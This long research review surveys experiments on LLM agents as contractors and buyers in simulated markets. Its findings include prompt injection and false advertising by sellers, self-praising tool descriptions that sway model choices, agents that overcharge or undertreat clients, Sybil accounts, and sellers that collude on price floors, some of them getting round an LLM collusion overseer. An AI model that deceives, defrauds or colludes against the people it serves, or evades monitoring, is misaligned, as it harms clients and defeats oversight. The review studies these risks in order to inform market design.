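AI-Work, the simulated labour market whose reputation formula appeared earlier, tests different rules. In each round, a contractor either bids for jobs or trains one skill, which closes a tenth of the gap between that skill's current level and perfection. A formula, rather than clients, ranks the bids by reputation and price, with somewhat more weight on reputation. In the main experiments, contractors don't do real work. The program draws a performance score that depends on their hidden skill, so a poor score can result from low skill but not from shirking.

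In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, contractors undercut one another when the platform published the winning prices from the previous round. Late in the runs, the average winning bid fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget. Contractors also trained less, so clients may later get less skilled work. The fall in prices appeared in every version of the market tested, with five runs of each.

The theory of bidding rings suggested the opposite, because published prices help a ring catch members that undercut it. Both can be true, because publishing prices also helps competing contractors undercut each other, and AI-Work's contractors had no channel for reaching an agreement. The AI-Work result therefore doesn't show that publishing prices is safe for a client that already faces a ring.

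Another experiment compared a flat fee, which paid contractors their full bid however well they performed, with performance pay, which multiplied the bid by the contractor's performance score. Under performance pay, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the paper's scale, and it rose in every version of the market. Training also increased on average, but less reliably, and the size of the increase depended on how noisy and persistent the reputation scores were.

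Performance pay gives contractors a direct incentive to train. For example, one round of training raises a contractor's skill from 0.40 to 0.46. If its performance matches its skill, its pay on a \$10 bid rises from \$4.00 to \$4.60 on every later job. Under a flat fee, it receives \$10 either way, so training pays off only by raising its reputation. Some of the benefit to clients may come from paying less for mediocre work, which would happen even if nobody trained.

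AI-Work measures performance without error, which makes performance pay look easier than it is. In Diagon, payment also depended on quality, but the client had to judge the work and in effect marked it as pass or fail. Such a client would pay the contractor in this example about the same at a skill of 0.46 as at 0.40. AI-Work also tests contractors after they train and publishes the results as part of their reputation, a service that a real marketplace would have to pay for.

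### Contractors that take many jobs at once

A human freelancer can do a limited amount of work in a day, while an AI contractor can run many copies of itself. In a market with 16 jobs per round and a limit of three jobs per contractor, at least six contractors get work. If the limit is eight, two contractors can take all 16 jobs.

The experiments in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* raised the number of jobs a contractor could hold at once from one to eight. Inequality rose sharply when there were few types of job, because the contractors with the best reputations could accept nearly every job they were likely to win. It rose much less when there were many types. In a related comparison between markets where contractors could hold several jobs at once, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. Contractors earn a separate reputation for each type, so the leader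 in one type starts with no advantage in another.

These figures show the effect of the matching and reputation rules alone, because the 100 contractors acted at random and used no LLM. Real contractors may be harder to separate by type of work, because a strong LLM is often good at many types. If one model is the best at 50 of 64 types, having many types won't stop its owner from dominating the market.

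A limit on jobs per contractor would also help against collusion, because it would spread jobs across more contractors, and collusion is harder to sustain among six contractors than between two. But the limit applies to each account, so an owner that wants 15 jobs under a three-job limit can open five accounts.

The paper's LLM contractors also differed greatly in how well they bid. In a market of eight LLMs and two simple programs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the work, 15.0%, with winning bids averaging 55% of the budget. GPT-5 took 14.2%, with winning bids averaging 74%. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and took 3.7%, less than either simple program.

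In a separate test, every LLM contractor ran on GPT-5, but some were prompted to assess their own ability, study their rivals and plan ahead. They won 14.3% of the work, against 9.7% for contractors with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gain came from better bidding and brought clients no better work, and the contractors' average reputation was slightly lower, at 2.83 stars compared with 2.97. A contractor that studies its rivals' prices can use the same skill to undercut them or to raise its own prices when they raise theirs.

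### Guaranteeing trades or punishing cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight sets of rules in a market for goods. Eighteen agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3, each make one of three goods and benefit only from consuming the other two. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and earns 3 for each unit it consumes, so everybody gains from trade. But an agent that receives an offer can take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The prompt tells each agent that it has no obligation to cooperate.

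In every version the agents can talk, and they remember how their partners behaved. After 50 rounds, disruptive agents that always cheat begin to arrive, and by round 151 there are 16 of them. The table gives the points that an average honest agent earned:

| Rule added | Rounds 1–50, no disruptive agents | Rounds 151–200, 16 disruptive agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
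| Agents can cut ties and form new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with a penalty | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation works like a simple escrow service. If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, it exchanges the goods, so neither can cheat. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades, and no agent cheated in the rest.

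Four of the seven added rules did worse than no rule at all. Most of the shortfall under the two worst rules was present before any disruptive agent arrived. In the first 50 rounds, agents that could spend points to punish others earned 129 points less than agents with no added rule, and in the last 50 they earned 123 less. Ng and Shen attribute the failure to free-riding, with each agent leaving the others to spend points on punishment. But if agents had declined to punish, the market should have done about as well as one without the rule. Honest agents may instead have been punishing one another, which would lower earnings because each point spent on punishment destroys three of the target's points.

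Binding contracts failed because agents had to propose, review and sign each one before trading, so they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with no added rule. They also broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. The penalty was 6 points, twice the value of consuming one unit, so breaking a small contract usually left an agent worse off. Some agents probably broke contracts because they had run out of goods, not because they meant to cheat.

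Ng and Shen then tried to disrupt the mediated market with hostile agents that could reason and lie. The most effective attack reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3%. The attackers cited real trades and added claims nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Vague accusations did less harm because agents could compare them with the public record.

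Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The first and crudest version of the lying agents raised honest agents' earnings by 14.0%. Ng and Shen suggest that these agents helped by giving the others more chances to trade. The gain could also be due to chance, in which case the 13.3% loss could be too. Differences as small as the one between reputation scores and no rule, about 9%, may not recur in a second run. The gap between mediation and paid punishment is much more likely to recur.

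The mediator also charged no fee. If the agents had behaved the same way, a fee of roughly 1.3 points per mediated trade would have erased mediation's advantage over having no rule. Most agents could still have paid this fee, since an honest agent gains about 2 points from a mediated trade.

A unit of a good is also much easier to check than a summary of a contract clause. A mediator can make sure that the contractor gets paid and the client gets a file, which would stop a client from keeping good work without paying, but it can't tell whether the summary in the file is correct. For subtasks, mediation would therefore prevent only the cheating that is already easiest to see.

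### Markets inside one system

Some developers use markets to divide work among agents they control. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a project from Harvard and MIT, agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the agent that completes the task collects the reward. If the first agent bids 3, and the second bids 5 and finishes a task worth 10, the first makes a profit of 2 and the second a profit of 5. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and writes new ones by varying the instructions of rich agents and correcting those of failed ones.

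The agent economy's best run solved 57.0% of a set of maths problems, but its average run solved only 43.9%. A single agent that used the same model without restrictions solved 51.9%. In a test on financial questions, the economy averaged 52.5% and the single agent 45.0%. Removing the auction lowered the score by 4.5 points, while removing the step that corrects failed agents lowered it by 26.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from rewriting bad instructions rather than from the bidding.

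No agent in *Economy of Minds* can misstate its costs, because the designer's rule fixes each agent's bid when it enters. The agents also share one owner, who has no reason to make them cheat one another. The paper is therefore evidence that prices can help organise a team, but not that agents with different owners can trade safely. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a similar design, in which both the agents and the platform made a profit on a simulated news-research task.

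### Rules that helped, rules that backfired

The two clearest improvements came from performance pay in AI-Work and mediation in the goods market, and in both cases the program could determine whether a contractor had performed. Diagon is the only one of the three markets where clients could misjudge the work, and they underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Telling Diagon's agents to be honest or collaborative didn't reliably help. The April version found that honesty instructions raised disputes, while the July revision, with ten runs of each experiment, finds no consistent effect. More disputes wouldn't necessarily be bad, because an honest client should refuse to pay in full for failed work, and Diagon counts that refusal as a dispute.

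Pressure on weak agents mostly backfired. When Liu and colleagues removed three agents every three rounds instead of one every six, quality and wealth both fell sharply. The faster rate meant about 24 removals over 24 rounds in a market of 25 agents. One possible reason, from the theory of repeated dealing, is that an agent about to disappear has little to gain from a good record. But even under the harsher rule, the average agent had a 96% chance of surviving each round, so the constant loss of experienced agents with known records may have mattered just as much.

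The automatic fines in the goods market are an exception, since honest agents earned 7% more with them than with no added rule. The gains were also most evenly shared under the fines, with a Gini coefficient of 0.068, compared with 0.221 under mediation. Unlike the paid punishments and the complaints, the fines cost the victim nothing, and they depended on the program's error-free record of cheating.

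The findings on reputation conflict. In Diagon, agents that paid their contractors a larger share of the bid tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market sidelines unfair clients. It could also mean that clients that chose good contractors had good reason to pay in full. In the goods market, earnings were lower with a public reputation score than without one.

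Part of the disagreement may come from how each market scores newcomers. Diagon shows a new agent's average payment as zero, which is lower than any agent with a history can have, since clients must pay at least half. AI-Work starts newcomers in the middle, at 0.5. The goods market starts them at a perfect 1.0 and lowers the score by 10% after each act of cheating, so a new agent that cheats five times in a row still scores 0.59. Diagon's rule removes any reason to abandon a bad record for a new account, but it is hardest on honest newcomers. In the goods market, the score worked better when agents could also use it to drop bad partners and find new ones.

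It is also unclear how well LLM agents trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. Human traders in such markets usually settle on a price that lets nearly all worthwhile trades happen. The LLM agents reached that price more slowly or not at all, and they missed more of the gains from trade. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports more favourable results for rules that pair participants by their ranked preferences, without prices. The theory's main predictions held, and agents lied about their preferences when the rule rewarded it.

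This may be because an agent in a matching market can work out its best move from the rules, which some of the LLMs recognised by name, while a trader in a price market has to discover what others will pay. Contractors in a subtask market face both problems, so they may quickly exploit a badly designed payment rule but take a long time to arrive at a sensible price.

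## Experiments on false claims, fake identities and dishonest service

Payment rules that reward honest reports assume that a contractor knows how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this assumption with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model predicted, before trying, whether it would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its own success rate, though most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

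*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models judge themselves, reports that smaller models are overconfident on most kinds of task, while larger models are overconfident mainly on difficult ones. A client that outsources the jobs it finds difficult may therefore encounter overconfidence even from larger models.

Barkan and colleagues then attached payoffs to the predictions. A model received nine job offers in a row. It earned \$1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, lost \$1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. It had a 50% chance of being able to do each job, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of \$0.50 per offer. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so they responded to rewards and fines as the theory of payment rules assumes. But they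 accepted too many jobs because those estimates were too high.

Suppose a contractor succeeds at 70% of simple jobs and 30% of difficult ones, but believes the figures are 90% and 60%. With a \$1 reward for success and a \$1 fine for failure, a job is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 50%. The contractor accepts both kinds and earns nothing on average if they are equally common. If it knew the true figures, it would accept only the simple jobs and earn an average of \$0.40 on each. A marketplace could correct much of this error, because the contractor still ranks the jobs in the right order. Once the contractor has a record of succeeding at 30% of its "60%" jobs, the marketplace can treat later claims of 60% as 30%. This doesn't work for a new account, or for an old one that has switched to a different model.

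Some models learned from failure during the nine offers. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Both models could see their earlier attempts and the results. A contractor that keeps no memory between jobs would learn nothing unless its owner kept that record for it.

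On longer, multi-step programming jobs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. A client that asks for a progress estimate halfway through may therefore get a worse answer than at the start. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

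### Wording that wins the job

The client then has to choose between such claims, and wording alone can decide which one it picks. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two software tools that did exactly the same thing and changed only one tool's description. They ran each of 258 requests with the tools in both orders, so that a preference for the first tool listed would cancel out. The table shows how often the models correctly used the edited tool for each time they correctly used the original:

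| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the best, with a request for priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| An example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A claim that Google developed it | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| A claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models. Across ten models, the tool with the self-praising description was chosen 82% of the time and the original 7%. Of the five additions, only the usage example helped the model use the tool.

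The order of the list mattered more than most of the edits. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 77% and never used the second correctly.

The advantage shrinks once rivals copy the tactic. A tool with several edits to its description barely beat one that only praised itself, 38% to 37%. If every contractor boasts, none of them benefits, but one that switched to a plain, accurate description would still lose work to the rest.

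These results may exaggerate the danger for a client choosing between contractors. The two tools were identical, so the models got the same quality whichever they chose, and the test doesn't show whether they would pick a tool that boasts over a better one. Faghih and colleagues also tested tools rather than agents. But sellers write their own Agent Cards, just as they write tool descriptions, and a client often can't see the real difference in quality.

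### False advertising when the client can ask questions

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave the client more information. In its simulated market, LLM agents order meals or hire tradespeople for their users. A client agent searches for businesses, asks them about prices and services, receives proposals and pays for one. A suitable order is worth twice its average price to the user, and an unsuitable one is worth nothing. If the average price is \$10 and the user pays that, a suitable order therefore gains the user \$10 and an unsuitable one loses \$10.

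Some businesses put false material in their descriptions. They invented awards or customer reviews, spread scares about rivals, or planted text that posed as an instruction to the AI reading it, which is called prompt injection. The models differed widely:

| Client model | False awards, reviews and scares | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
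| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Paid the cheat more | Often paid only the cheat |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Paid the cheat more, especially for false awards and reviews | Often paid only the cheat |

GPT-4.1 resisted false advertising in this experiment, though a single boastful sentence swayed it heavily in the tool test. One likely reason is that here it could ask about prices and services and compare those instead of descriptions. A client buying a subtask can also ask questions, but the answers are harder to check than a menu. It would probably resist false claims better than GPT-4.1 did in the tool test, but less well than it did here.

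Even the models that resisted manipulation strongly preferred the first proposal they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired tradespeople, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a faster offer can beat a better one. The percentages alone don't prove this, because the proposal test may have used three identical businesses, as their related test of search rankings did. If so, the client lost nothing by taking the first offer. Better evidence comes from a test that increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. Users' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted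 only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led clients to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted.

A contractor can exploit this habit without lying. It can send a proposal immediately, before working out whether it can do the job, and a rival that takes a minute to read the specification will lose. The client's owner can prevent this with ordinary software that holds every proposal until a deadline and then shows them all to the model in random order. Diagon's sealed bids removed much of this advantage.

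The models in *Magentic Marketplace* all date from October 2025 or earlier, so the table's ranking is weak evidence about models in use now. The differences between models are more likely to have lasted, since many owners will run a small, cheap model as their client even when stronger ones exist.

### One seller with nine of the twelve accounts

A client that learns to distrust descriptions may rely on reputation scores instead, but a seller can attack those scores with Sybil identities. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates this attack in a used-car market called the Lemon Market, where 12 LLM sellers offer cars to 12 LLM buyers over 50 rounds. One party secretly runs three, six or nine of the seller accounts and advertises cars worth \$5,000 as much better ones. It writes each account's listings in a different style so they don't look related.

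In each round, a buyer sees up to five random listings and can buy one car. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and rates the seller. A seller's reputation score is the share of its last ten ratings that were positive. When the score of one of the cheat's accounts falls below 0.3, the cheat retires that account and opens a new one with a starting score of 0.8.

A single fraud can cost a buyer far more than an honest sale gains them. Suppose a buyer pays \$45,000 for a car advertised as mint. The buyer gains \$5,000 if the seller is honest, because the car is worth \$50,000, but loses \$40,000 if the seller is cheating. Buying at that price is profitable on average only if the chance of fraud is below one in nine.

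Karten and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers. For these models, they report the cheat's share of sellers' revenue rather than how often buyers spotted the cheat. When the cheat ran three of the 12 seller accounts, it took less than 5% of the revenue. When it ran nine, or 75% of the accounts, it took 10% to 17%. The buyers avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less, with bids falling from about ten per round to six. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because the market with nine fraudulent accounts had only three honest sellers.

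Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the cheating seller's accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers didn't use this difference systematically. A rule against buying from anyone below 0.7 would have blocked most of the accounts whose scores had fallen, but not new accounts, which start at 0.8. A minimum of 0.9 would have blocked the cheating seller's new accounts too, but also every honest new seller.

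Karten and colleagues wrote a warning prompt that told buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, check the seller's score and look for patterns across listings. With six fraudulent accounts and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the cheat's share of revenue by roughly 30%, and the buyers' average result improved from a heavy loss to nearly breaking even.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a guardian against fraud. It practised on simulated markets that became harder as it improved, with the number of fraudulent accounts rising from three to about seven. Its detection rate was 88% before training and 92% after, but the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, so the gain could be mostly noise. The trained model still bought from fraudulent accounts at a rate of 11%, and it bought from honest sellers at a rate of only 17% to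 33%. A buyer can detect more fraud simply by refusing more cars, so a high detection rate is of little use if the buyer rarely buys from honest sellers.

### How Agent Bazaar builds its score

Karten and colleagues summarise each model in one number, the Economic Alignment Score. Their trained 9B model scored 0.79, the highest of 20 models. The open model Hermes 3 405B scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. The score is an average of four parts:

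$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\left[(1-b)(1-v) + d(1-x) + m + g\right]$$

Here $b$ is the share of firms that go bankrupt, $v$ is price volatility, $d$ is the detection rate for fraudulent accounts, $x$ is the rate of purchases from those accounts, $m$ is the share of the market that survives and $g$ is the agents' profit. Karten and colleagues scale each part by the best result any tested model achieved, so adding a new model can change the existing models' scores.

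Only the second part measures fraud, as the first comes from a separate simulation in which five firms sell the same product. Without intervention, the firms often undercut one another until they were selling below cost. In the standard version, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, but none run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The trained model learned to keep its price above cost, which also helped some competitors survive.

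Training raised the 9B model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, but almost all of this gain must have come from parts of the score other than catching fraud. If the model's rate of fraudulent purchases was 11% both before and after training, the rise in detection from 88% to 92% adds only about 0.01 to the score before scaling. The 0.79 is therefore poor evidence that a small trained model protects a client from Sybil identities better than a larger one.

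The design of the comparison also favours the trained model. Karten and colleagues chose what the score measures, then trained their model in the same two simulated markets on rewards that overlap with the score. The other 19 models had no such training. The result shows that training can produce behaviour that scores well, but a fairer test would use a market that the model was not trained in.

### Cheap work at the full price

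Fraud is harder to punish when the client doesn't know what it needed. Economists study this problem with a game about credence goods, and two recent studies have run it with LLM agents. Four contractors compete for four clients. Each client has a problem that is equally likely to be small or large, and only the contractor can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the contractor 2 and solves only small problems. An expensive treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. A client earns 10 if its problem is solved and 0 if it isn't, minus the price in either case. A client that hires nobody earns 1.6.

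Contractors set a price for each treatment in advance. They can then cheat in three ways, each of which has an equivalent in subcontracted work:

| Fraud | In the game | Reviewing a supplier contract |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Giving the cheap treatment for a large problem | Skimming a complicated contract with a cheap model and missing the clause that matters |
| Overtreatment | Giving the expensive treatment for a small problem | Running a strong model at length on a standard clause |
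| Overcharging | Giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one | Running the cheap model and billing for the strong one |

Model substitution on an easy job is overcharging. On a difficult job, it is usually undertreatment as well.

Without further rules, a contractor that cares only about profit will always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Clients who expect this will pay at most 3, because the cheap treatment solves only half of all problems. At that price, a client earns 2 on average and a contractor earns 1.

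The game can include either of two rules. Under verifiability, clients can see which treatment they got, so overcharging is impossible. Competition should then push prices to 3 and 7, where the contractor earns 1 on either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. In a subtask market, a proof of which model ran would also prevent overcharging. Under liability, the contractor must solve the problem, though it can still overtreat or overcharge. In theory, either rule lets clients earn 5 on average and contractors 1.

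In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran the game for a single round with Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing both sides. He gave the contractors either no goal or one of three: their own profit, fairness, or the greatest combined profit for both sides. Whatever the contractors' goal, every client hired a contractor under liability and none did without it. The combined income of the four clients and four contractors was 24 with liability and 6.4 without it.

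Most contractors overcharged under liability. Only those told to be fair usually charged the honest price, doing so 98% of the time. Contractors told to maximise combined profit overcharged 92% of the time, which is consistent with their goal because overcharging moves money from client to contractor without reducing the total. Even with this overcharging, the four clients earned a combined 8.64, more than the 6.4 they would have earned by staying out.

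The clients did well under liability because the rules of the game made undertreatment impossible. A real market would need someone to judge the work, so the experiment shows how much a guarantee would help clients but not how to provide one.

### Sixteen rounds of the same fraud

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the game with GPT-5.1. With a single round and no extra rules, clients again stayed out of the market unless the contractors had been told to maximise combined profit. Those contractors attracted nearly every client with prices at or below cost. Liability again brought in every client.

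Under verifiability, clients responded to how high prices were and ignored the incentives those prices created. Contractors with no stated goal charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, making a profit of 2 on the first and 1 on the second. A client should therefore have expected the cheap treatment every time, which would earn it 1 on average, less than its outside option of 1.6. Every client hired one anyway. Contractors told to maximise their own profit charged about 5 and 9, which earned them 3 either way and gave them no reason to cheat. No client hired them, which turned out to be the right choice because most of these contractors planned to cheat anyway.

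When the game ran for 16 rounds, contractors cut their prices and clients returned. If contractors sought their own profit, almost all clients were hiring from the fourth round on. Clients learned their profit after each round, so they could see when they had paid for a treatment that didn't work. Even so, these contractors continued the fraud by undertreating almost every large problem, and clients mostly kept hiring them as long as the price was low.

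In half of the repeated markets, clients could recognise a contractor they had used before. There was no public score, so reputation rested on each client's own experience. Erlei and Meub report that reputation raised the group's income from 234 to 322 over 16 rounds when contractors had no stated goal, but lowered it by about a third when contractors sought their own profit. Verifiability also sometimes lowered income, although it should have helped.

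These mixed effects may have arisen because the share of small problems, which should have been half, varied between conditions. If contractors almost always give the cheap treatment, which works only on small problems, clients' profits give a rough estimate of that share. With profit-seeking contractors and no reputation, clients hired 66.6% of the time, paid 3.95 and earned 2.50 on average, which implies that about 69% of their problems were small. With reputation, the same calculation gives 48%. When contractors had no stated goal, the figures are about 63% without reputation and 73% with it. In both cases, income moved in the same direction as the share of small problems.

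The study's regressions are consistent with this. For contractors with no stated goal, only 1,464 of 1,920 observations included at least one client with a large problem. An even mix would have produced about 1,800.

The next table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each market captured. Zero means that the group earned no more than if every client had stayed out, and 100% means that contractors solved every problem at the lowest cost. The "even mix" columns keep the reported rates of hiring and undertreatment but assume that half of the problems were small:

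| Rule | No stated goal, reported | No stated goal, even mix | Own profit, reported | Own profit, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 25% | 50% | 21% |
| Reputation | 78% | 36% | 19% | 25% |
| Verifiability | 9% | 31% | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 50% | 32% | 35% | 32% |

With an even mix, both rules help a little. This is an approximation, because clients with worse luck might have hired less often. But the corrected figures are a better fit than the reported ones for the behaviour that Erlei and Meub observed. If contractors undertreat every large problem, the market can capture at most 32% of the possible gain, even when every client hires. Reputation and verifiability barely changed how often contractors undertreated, so neither could have changed the result much.

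### Contractors told to be fair

A one-sentence instruction had a far larger effect than either rule. Contractors told to care about fairness, or about combined profit, undertreated at most 13% of large problems in the repeated markets, and usually less than 7%. These markets captured 75% to 95% of the possible gain. The same model can therefore act as an honest or a thoroughly dishonest contractor, depending on its owner's prompt.

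A contractor's owner may have little reason to ask for honesty. In the markets without verifiability, contractors that maximised combined profit lost money because they set their prices too low. In the markets with verifiability, fair contractors earned more than selfish ones, averaging 0.85 per round compared with 0.54 when clients couldn't recognise them, and 1.15 compared with 0.85 when they could. However, all four contractors in each market had the same goal. A selfish contractor in a market of fair ones might have taken all their clients by charging slightly less, since clients chose mainly by price.

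Clients could reward honest contractors if they could identify them. In another of Erlei's experiments, sellers of a service could let an LLM act for them and choose its goal. When buyers could see that goal, sellers whose LLM served both sides attracted more buyers, and the market became much more efficient. The gain disappeared when sellers could hide the goal. In an agent market, a contractor would have to prove that it was running the prompt it had published. Trusted hardware could provide that proof, but publishing the prompt might reveal methods that the contractor wants to keep from its rivals.

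### When the client is itself an agent

People and LLM agents make different mistakes as clients. In Erlei's single-round game without extra rules, about two-thirds of human buyers hired a human seller and 44% to 50% hired an LLM, while no LLM buyer hired anyone. Over repeated rounds, however, LLM agents hired too readily. In markets with profit-seeking contractors and reputation, clients as a group earned 55 over 16 rounds, but would have earned 102 by never hiring. An uneven mix of problems doesn't explain this shortfall, because close to half of the problems in those markets were small.

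Agents also tended to pick the same contractor. Without reputation or verifiability, contractors hired by at least one default GPT-5.1 client had 3.0 such clients on average, compared with 1.5 in an earlier experiment with people. In a large market, many clients running the same model could choose the same dishonest contractor at once, since a boast that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

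Some weaknesses of agent clients are easier to fix than the same weaknesses in people. A client's owner can delay a decision until all the proposals are in, remove praise from descriptions before the model reads them, and do the arithmetic in ordinary code. In the 16-round game, a program could have compared the price with the chance of success. At a price of 4, work that succeeds half of the time earns the client 1 on average, so the client should have declined to hire and kept its 1.6.

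That program would have to know the chance of success, and a client buying subtasks gets less evidence of it than the buyers in these experiments did. The used-car buyers saw the true quality of every car they bought, and the clients in the credence-goods game saw their profit after every round. A client that buys a summary of an indemnification clause may not discover a mistake until a legal dispute, if ever. By then it may have hired the same contractor hundreds of times and given it a good rating each time.

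## Experiments on collusion between LLM agents

Contractors can also cheat together, and several research groups have tested whether LLM agents will. Their results are easy to misread because the experiments differ in whether the prompt tells agents to cooperate or only to make money, whether agents can message one another or see only prices, whether they all run the same model, and whether they meet once or many times. If agents collude after a prompt has explained how, the experiment shows that they can collude, but it is weak evidence of what they would do for an owner who asked only for profit.

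### Sellers with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a profit goal and varied whether the sellers could talk. Five LLM sellers and five LLM buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. In each round, every seller named an asking price and every buyer a bid. The market paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Each lot cost the seller \$80 and was worth \$100 to the buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round.

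Each seller saw the current bids and asks, those of the last five rounds, past trades and its own notes. In the main version, it could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt contained no suggestions about what to write.

Agrawal and colleagues looked at whether sellers asked for more than \$90 and whether their asks moved closer together. They also had GPT-4.1-mini read each seller's private reasoning, without the messages, and score it for coordination from 1 (little or none) to 4. The model gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task ten times, which shows that the scores were consistent but doesn't establish that they were accurate.

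The sellers in this table all ran on GPT-4.1:

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | \$87.71 | \$613 | 79 |
| Messages | \$90.52 | \$451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | \$86.24 | \$365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | \$96.26 | \$378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | \$96.16 | \$450 | 28 |

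The last column is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing the profit by the average margin over cost.

When sellers could exchange messages, they scored higher for coordination and asked for higher, more similar prices. Trade prices rose by \$2.81, but the 95% ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the rise may be due to chance. The sellers also seem to have earned less, because they held out for high prices and missed sales. Buyers' estimated total gain fell from about \$980 to \$410, and roughly four-fifths of that loss came from trades that never happened. These figures are also uncertain because profits varied a lot between sessions, but they suggest that contractors who collude badly could hurt a client mainly by leaving jobs undone.

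A price above \$90 is also weak evidence of collusion, and the comparison with the silent market is more informative. Agrawal and colleagues treat \$90 as the competitive price because it is midway between cost and value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, everyone can trade at any price from \$80 to \$100, and competition doesn't favour any price in that range.

The choice of model made no clear difference to prices. The average price was \$91.44 for sellers running GPT-4.1, \$88.63 for those running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and \$89.37 for a mixed group, and the ranges again overlapped. Both models date from the first half of 2025.

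### An overseer and a demanding boss

The overseer was another LLM that read the sellers' messages. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their licence if they colluded. Once the overseer gave the highest collusion score, the market limited all messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent an arrow or the word "wait". Even so, the average price was \$4.28 lower than with unmonitored messages, and here the ranges don't overlap. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the shorter messages.

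This effect disappeared when the CEO told sellers in a message that management was tracking their average selling price and would decommission agents that didn't keep healthy margins. Adding the overseer then lowered the price by only \$0.10.

The price increase alone doesn't prove that the pressure caused collusion, because a seller judged by its average price has a reason to refuse low-priced sales even if it ignores its rivals. An owner could make the same mistake by rewarding a contractor for its margin on each job instead of its total profit.

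### Price floors in a trading game

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports more blatant agreements. Three buyers and three sellers, all LLMs, traded for eight rounds and could use a chat channel. Their instructions were to maximise profit and did not mention coordination. The post reports that all 13 models tested used the channel to agree on minimum prices. Some sellers also took turns at making the best sale, which lets colluding sellers share profits without paying each other.

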